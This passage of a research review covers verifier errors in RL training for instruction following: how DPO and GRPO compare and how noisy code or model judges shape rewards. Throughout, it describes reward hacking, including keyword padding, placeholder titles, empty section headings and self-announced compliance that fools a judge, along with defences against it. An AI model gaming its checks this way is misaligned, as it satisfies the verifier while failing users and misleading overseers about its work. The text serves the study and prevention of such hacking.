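On IFEval, GRPO scored 8.9 points higher than DPO from one starting model and 10.0 points higher from the other. Both gaps are about twice the difference between the best and worst verifiers in CRPL's test. On the unfamiliar constraints in IFBench, GRPO's lead shrank to 3.4 and 1.3 points. DPO appears to have lowered the second model's IFEval score, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the scores before and after training use the same setting, strict or loose.

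DPO and GRPO used the same code, so label accuracy can't explain the gap between them. DPO could use a prompt only if one of five other models had met every constraint, and Pyatkin and colleagues note that these models tended to succeed on the same easy prompts and fail on the same hard ones. GRPO scores the trained model's own responses and can use harder prompts, as long as some of those responses do better than others.

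Other studies differ on how much a model gains from training on its own responses. AutoIF measured the share of IFEval prompts on which Qwen2-7B met every constraint under loose checking. Sampling new responses from the model during DPO raised this share from 44.7% to 46.6% with data from Qwen2-72B, but only from 59.3% to 59.5% with data from GPT-4. In CRPL, the model scored 76.9% on IFEval when the method used its own responses, and 90.7% when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote them. A much stronger model can evidently supply chosen responses that the trained model would rarely produce, and this can outweigh a moderate difference in label accuracy.

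### What a clean experiment would vary

A clean test would start with a fixed pool of responses whose correct verdicts are known, then add errors on purpose. Cho and colleagues did something similar by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of pairs and training every method on the same corrupted data. But swapping produces only reversed pairs, while a verifier's errors can also produce pairs of two good responses or two bad ones. To imitate a verifier, researchers would need to change the verdicts before building the pairs.

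Comparing the effects of false positives and false negatives would also require deciding what counts as an equal amount of error. In a pool of 750 compliant and 250 violating responses, an error rate of 10% on each side produces 75 false negatives and 25 false positives. Comparing 50 errors of each kind would instead mean failing 6.7% of the compliant responses or passing 20% of the violating ones. Equal counts would show which kind of error does more harm per mislabeled response, while equal rates would be more useful for choosing between verifiers.

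The pattern of errors needs to vary as well. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models with GRPO on programming problems and flipped 10% of the test results in four different ways. Qwen3 8B's final score was 0.884 without errors, 0.883 when they flipped all the results for a problem together, and 0.852 when they flipped each result independently. Some of these settings had only two training runs, but the scores suggest that the error rate alone doesn't determine the damage. Plesner and colleagues also tried unequal rates of false positives and false negatives, but caution that their design can't isolate a general trade-off between precision and recall.

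Real verifiers also make systematic errors, such as always missing the same kind of violation. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied a verifier that accepted wrong numerical answers within a certain range of the correct one. The trained models did worse when this range lay entirely above or below the correct answer, even though it was half as wide. An experiment on constraints could compare random errors with the same number of errors concentrated on one type of constraint, such as word limits.

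One set of runs should hold the number of pairs, the prompts and the gap between responses constant, to isolate the effect of wrong labels. Another should let the number of pairs fall as the verifier becomes stricter, as happens in practice. Both sets should include DPO and GRPO. The test prompts should contain types of constraint that never appeared in training, with human labels for the soft ones.

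The test would also have to be much larger than CRPL's. At scores of around 82%, reliably detecting a three-point difference takes roughly 2,500 independent responses from each model, although using the same prompts for every model would reduce this. Each setting would need several training runs. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, the final scores of four error-free Qwen3 8B runs had a standard deviation of 1.3 points. If constraint training varies as much, two runs of the same set-up would often differ by more than the 1.4-point gap between CRPL's separate and single functions.

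## What happens when a model is optimised directly against the checks

In online reinforcement learning, such as GRPO, the verifier's mistakes affect what the model writes next. If the verifier passes a response that violates a constraint, the next batch contains more responses like it, and the verifier rewards those too. A mistake that affects one response in a thousand at the start can affect most responses by the end of training. A wrong label in a set of preference pairs does not spread to other pairs in this way.

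Developers accept this risk because online training often works better. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with GRPO, an online method, on its own synthetic instructions. Even with 64 responses sampled per instruction, only 20% of the instructions produced a usable DPO pair. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's IFEval score fell from 72.6% to 71.5% with DPO, while GRPO, with the safeguards described below, raised it to 83.7%.

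### Random errors and predictable errors

Suppose a compliant response passes with probability *s* and a violating one with probability *f*. Let *r* be 1 if the response complies and 0 if it doesn't. The expected reward is

$$s\,r + f(1-r) = f + (s-f)\,r$$

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the constant *f* at the front drops out and the model learns from the gap *s* − *f*. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a theoretical study of GRPO with noisy verifiers, calls this gap *J*. It finds that as long as *J* is positive, noise mainly changes how long training takes, not where it ends up. When *J* is zero, the verdicts contain no information about compliance.

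GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If a share *p* of a large group complies, a share *q* = *f* + (*s* − *f*)*p* passes, and the average advantages of compliant and violating responses differ by

$$\frac{s-f}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

When a quarter of the responses comply, this difference is 2.31 with a perfect verifier, 2.02 with *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.05, and 0.92 with a lenient verifier that has *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.5. The lenient verifier keeps about 40% of the difference that a perfect one gives, and training still favours compliant responses.

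That conclusion depends on *f* being the same for every violation. Suppose a judge passes 95% of compliant responses and 5% of ordinary violations, but always passes a response that announces its own compliance, such as "Here is a suitably playful description". If half of the model's responses comply and 1% are false announcements, the average *f* is about 0.07, so the judge looks very accurate in a test. But a false announcement always receives a reward of 1.00, while compliance without an announcement averages 0.95, and a model that makes the announcement gets no extra reward for complying as well.

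GRPO usually includes a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. If the penalty has strength β, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. At β = 0.01, the odds of a false announcement over plain compliance grow by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, from 1:50 to about 3:1. Real training may stop well before reaching those odds, but it moves towards them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar model, in which a judge's score is the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. It defines reward hacking as a rise in the bias term during training. Its examples of bias include a preference for long, flattering or self-certifying answers.

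A developer who sees only the rewards can't tell these cases apart. If the average reward is 0.90 and *s* is 0.95, the true compliance rate could be 89% with *f* = 0.50, or 29% with *f* = 0.88. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show more generally that the observations available during training are usually not enough to detect wrongly accepted responses, or to guarantee fewer of them without losing correct ones. They propose auditing some responses and using the results to correct the training signal, which works only if the correction outweighs the verifier's pressure towards errors.

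GRPO can also magnify a single verifier error. Suppose eight responses each meet four of five constraints, and the verifier wrongly passes the fifth constraint in one of them. That response gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38, exactly as if it had scored 1 and the rest 0. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues call this low-variance amplification. Their version of GRPO caps the advantages and adds a score relative to a fixed standard, which improved strict constraint satisfaction by up to 5.0 points over ordinary GRPO on Llama 3.2 3B. However, when every response in a group wrongly passes, the fixed standard causes the new version to reinforce them all, whereas ordinary GRPO gives them all zero advantage.

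### Code for hard constraints and a judge for soft ones

*VerIF* is the main test of combining code and a judge in online training. The researchers built its dataset, VerInstruct, by back-translation from 25,000 existing responses. Llama 3.1 70B proposed constraints, and scripts added length limits. Qwen2.5-72B then wrote code to check the hard constraints, and a manual check of that code found almost no errors. After filtering, about 22,000 instructions remained, with an average of 6.2 constraints each, and 77.7% of all the constraints are soft.

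During training, code returns 1 if the response meets every hard constraint and 0 otherwise. QwQ-32B evaluates all the soft constraints together and returns a single 1 or 0. The reward is the average of the two scores, so code determines half the reward although it checks fewer than a quarter of the constraints.

Before any training, the researchers tried several verifiers on Peng et al.'s reward test. The table shows how often each verifier picked the better of two responses, split by whether the worse response broke a hard or a soft constraint.

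| | Hard | Soft | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| QwQ-32B only | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B only | 19.7% | 45.3% | 28.6% |
| Code and QwQ-32B | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so a tie probably counted as a failure. The combined verifier is clearly the best, but the overall scores favour code. Judging from the figures, about three-quarters of the pairs depended on a hard constraint, while more than three-quarters of the constraints in VerInstruct are soft.

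In the main experiment, the researchers trained Tulu 3 SFT, a version of Tulu 3 8B that had not yet undergone preference training. They then repeated the run with parts of the verifier removed or replaced. The IFEval and CFBench columns give the percentage of instructions whose constraints were all met, and the Multi-IF column gives the score in the third turn of a conversation.

| | IFEval | Multi-IF | CFBench |
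|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |
| Code for hard, QwQ-32B for soft | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |
| QwQ-32B for everything | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70 |
| QwQ-32B for soft, hard constraints ignored | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73 |
| Code for hard, soft constraints ignored | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |
| Code for hard, Qwen2.5-72B for soft | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71 |

Removing the judge hurt performance most. On CFBench, which includes soft constraints, the model trained with only code checks did worse than before training. Its training instructions still included requests about style and content, but the reward didn't measure whether it followed them, so the model may have learned to neglect them.

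The last row is surprising because code can check every constraint in IFEval, yet changing only the judge of soft constraints lowered the IFEval score by 7.6 points. One possible reason is that the soft and hard scores are combined into a single reward, so a noisy soft score can outweigh a correct hard one. Qwen2.5-72B is a much noisier judge than QwQ-32B. In the IF-Critic data, when the judge saw the whole checklist, the gap *s* − *f* was about 0.24 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.56 for QwQ-32B. Those figures are for single constraints, so they are only a rough guide to how noisy one verdict on a whole set of constraints would be.

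The reward curves don't match the test results. Rewards were low and grew little in code-only training, but were higher and grew more in judge-only training. *VerIF* suggests that the judge may be easier to fit or hack. But a lenient judge also gives higher rewards for the same responses, because *f* is larger.

QwQ-32B was also slow. It ran on eight GPUs and took about 180 seconds to judge a batch of 512 responses, around 80% of the time for each training step. The researchers therefore fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 130,000 of QwQ-32B's judgements. This verifier took 120 seconds on one GPU, a twelfth of the GPU time. Tulu 3 SFT reached 80.0% on IFEval when trained with it, compared with 84.5% with QwQ-32B and 77.1% with the same 7B model before fine-tuning. The untuned verifier gave high rewards from the start, but they rose little, as the formula predicts when *f*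 is high and *s* − *f* is small.

### When soft constraints made training worse

Zeng and colleagues also trained on VerInstruct but reached almost the opposite conclusion. They split the data into hard constraints, which they checked with code, and soft constraints, which they checked with Qwen3-32B. They then trained four models on each part and on the mixture. Each cell gives the average over five benchmarks, then the CFBench score.

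| | Before training | Hard only | Soft only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.6 / 44 | 57.9 / 49 | 55.2 / 47 | 57.3 / 51 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.0 / 57 | 64.7 / 60 | 62.4 / 58 | 65.0 / 60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.6 / 55 | 62.4 / 57 | 61.5 / 56 | 62.0 / 57 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.7 / 17 | 46.5 / 22 | 44.1 / 22 | 46.7 / 25 |

Soft-only training produced the lowest average for every model, though it always improved on the starting point. Mixed data gave the highest average for Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3.2 3B, by 0.3 and 0.2 points, and hard-only data gave the highest for the other two. Three of the five benchmarks contain only hard constraints, which favours hard-only training. On CFBench, mixed data did at least as well as hard-only data for all four models.

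The soft-only model also received the highest rewards during training. Zeng and colleagues conclude that it had learned to exploit the judge's biases, which is plausible, but a lenient judge would give high rewards even if the model exploited nothing. Their human-labeled test of judges, described earlier, used responses from the model before training, so it can't show whether the judge became less accurate as the model changed. Scoring responses from the end of training with trusted labels would separate the two explanations.

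The conflict with *VerIF* is sharpest on IFEval. There, soft-only rewards beat hard-only rewards by 1.5 points in *VerIF* but lost by 3.0 points in Zeng and colleagues' runs with Qwen2.5-7B. Several differences could explain this:

- **Base model.** Zeng and colleagues trained finished chat models, while Tulu 3 SFT had been through ordinary fine-tuning only. A finished model may already handle tone and style well enough for a lenient judge to pass most of its responses, which leaves little to learn from. Hard-only training beat soft-only training across three model families, but none of the four models was at the same early stage as Tulu 3 SFT.
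- **Data share.** *VerIF* switched off one part of the reward, whereas Zeng and colleagues divided the training data. With code alone, *VerIF* left most of the constraints in its instructions unrewarded. If the hard-only data contained no soft constraints, the model had none to neglect. This could explain why CFBench fell by four points in *VerIF* and rose by five with Qwen2.5-7B.
- **Judging format.** *VerIF* asked for one verdict on all the soft constraints, and Zeng and colleagues describe judging constraints together as the usual practice. The format therefore probably doesn't explain the disagreement, but the choice of judge might. When judging soft constraints together, QwQ-32B was slightly more precise than Qwen3-32B.

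The difference in data seems the most convincing of these explanations, because it accounts for both the fall on CFBench and the different rankings. Judge quality also matters. When Zeng and colleagues replaced the Qwen3-32B judge with their small specialised classifiers, Qwen2.5-7B's average rose from 57.3 to 61.5, well above the 57.9 from hard-only training. The training data weren't identical, but the result suggests that the problem was poor verdicts on soft constraints rather than the constraints themselves.

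A third study supports using code checks together with a model judge. Weng and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 13,000 prompts, 5,000 of them from VerInstruct, and changed only the reward. The IFEval score rose from 57.1% to 65.7% when a model judged both a rubric and overall quality, and to 69.2% when they added code checks. A general reward model lowered the score to 56.1% but improved writing.

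Large developers appear to use similar mixtures. Weng and colleagues cite technical reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, among others, as evidence that large-scale training uses rubrics, model-generated judgements and program-based rewards.

### Meeting the constraints at the expense of the task

Even a perfect verifier can reward a bad response if the checklist leaves out the task. In one of Pyatkin and colleagues' examples, a user asks what discount would maximise a flower shop's profit. The answer must also have at least 972 words and six highlighted sections, include certain keywords such as "shoulder", and use "interview" at least five times. The trained model keeps repeating the keywords in bold and never solves the problem.

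Training on code checks raised a Tulu model's score on IFBench from 25.5 to 44.6. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a model to judge general helpfulness, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. When given the request without the constraints, GPT-4.1 also rated the original model's responses higher than the trained model's.

The Tulu model in *VerIF* moved in the opposite direction on AlpacaEval 2, rising from 7.9 to 22.0. But *VerIF* started from the weaker SFT model, and the two trained models ended up almost level, so the rise is weak evidence that judging soft constraints protects general quality.

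*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo et al., 2026) measured the problem in five set-ups with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. After training on code checks, average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rating of answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 on a scale of 1 to 10.

Some loss of quality is unavoidable, because a strict constraint can rule out the best answer. Quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts where the model failed the constraints before training and passed afterwards, and part of that drop may have been unavoidable. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model passed both before and after training. Meeting the constraints did not require this second drop, because the original model had met them with better answers.

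The same pattern appears in released models. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of checkpoints from OLMo 3, an openly documented model family whose reinforcement learning includes code-checked constraints. In every pair, the later checkpoint met more constraints but gave worse answers than the checkpoint after DPO. Among leading models, those with higher constraint scores tended to give worse answers. When DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in an explanation, it wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The answer passed the check but scored 2.00 for quality, compared with 9.33 for its answer without the constraint. Benchmarks can hide this problem. Yoon and colleagues note that Artificial Analysis, which compares models, measures instruction following only by IFBench's constraint score.

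Goldstein and colleagues tracked how the shortcut developed as they trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, the code-checked constraints that Pyatkin and colleagues released with IFBench. By step 180, the reward had reached its maximum of 1.0, while the median answer had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390, the median was 18 words, and some responses consisted of empty section headings or one repeated phrase. The IFBench score rose by 16 points, but scores on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, which also test the content of an answer, fell by 1.8 and 0.8 points.

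### Rewarding the task as well

The most direct defence is to include the task in the reward. When a response earned some credit from the code, Pyatkin and colleagues added 1 to its reward if a general reward model rated it highly and subtracted 0.5 if it didn't. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score reached only 30, so most of the earlier gain disappeared.

In LIFT-Train, a training set by Goldstein and colleagues, a model judges whether each section of a document covers what the user asked for, and these judgements supply most of the reward. After training, Qwen2.5-7B's answers didn't become drastically shorter, and its scores rose by 0.9 points on AdvancedIF and 0.3 on ComplexBench. Its score rose by almost 40 points on Goldstein and colleagues' own benchmark, but that benchmark uses the same scoring function as the training reward, so part of the gain could come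 from learning what the judge accepts.

Guo, Liang and colleagues' IFDecorator adds an intent check, in which a language model works out what the user wanted and judges whether the response provides it. The response gets a reward only if it passes this check and all the others. Suppose a user asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, and the model returns the placeholder "<<title>>". The formatting code would accept this response, but the intent check should reject it.

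To measure such shortcuts, Guo and colleagues wrote trap instructions that invite them. Simple rules then look for four signs of cheating: copied placeholders, dummy list items, pointless repetition, and section markers with no real content. The hack rate is the share of trap instructions on which the response shows at least one known sign:

$$\text{hack rate} = \frac{\text{trap instructions with at least one match}}{\text{all trap instructions}}$$

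The intent check reduced the hacking rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. When the reward came only from code, the rate rose as high as 65.74% during training, and a KL penalty didn't prevent high rates. A version without the intent check scored 90.0% on IFEval despite frequent hacking, so the hacking was not visible in the benchmark score.

The traps never affect the reward, so training doesn't reward the model for avoiding them. But they detect only shortcuts that someone has already thought of. A model that wrote a fluent but irrelevant title would pass them. The intent check might catch that title, but the check relies on a language model that can make predictable mistakes.

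Yoon and colleagues' method, CALIF, uses no judge. It uses the frozen original model to measure how likely a response is given the same request without its constraints. The lower limit is the likelihood of the original model's own answer to the constrained request, and the upper limit is the likelihood of its answer to the unconstrained request. A response between these limits gets a small bonus if it meets at least one constraint. A response below the lower limit keeps only the reward from the code, and a response above the upper limit gets no reward.

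The upper limit prevents another form of hacking, as the results for Qwen3-1.7B show.

| | Constraint satisfaction on IFBench | Answer quality (1–10) | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Code reward | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Code reward, strong KL penalty | 23.0% | 3.98 | not given |
| Code reward plus unlimited likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
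| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

When the bonus grew with any increase in likelihood, the model wrote long, repetitive text, which is easy to predict. A strong KL penalty preserved quality but prevented almost all improvement in following constraints. CALIF avoided both failures but gave up about two-thirds of the gain from the code reward. Across all five set-ups, it improved 40 of 45 scores on AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, while the code reward improved 14. CALIF depends on the original model already answering the plain request well, so it offers little protection where that model is weak.

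*Rubric Dropout* (2026) aims to make shortcuts less reliable by removing a random part of the checklist at each training step and scoring every response to the same prompt on the items that remain. A response template that satisfies a few easy items then gets less consistent rewards. The method doesn't help with a requirement that was never on the list, or with a bias that affects the judge's verdict on every item.

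Better judges have a similar limit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models against one verifier and evaluated them with three leading models from different families. Stronger verifiers wrongly marked far fewer criteria as met, but they still made some of these errors. When the rubric left out important kinds of failure, judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original.
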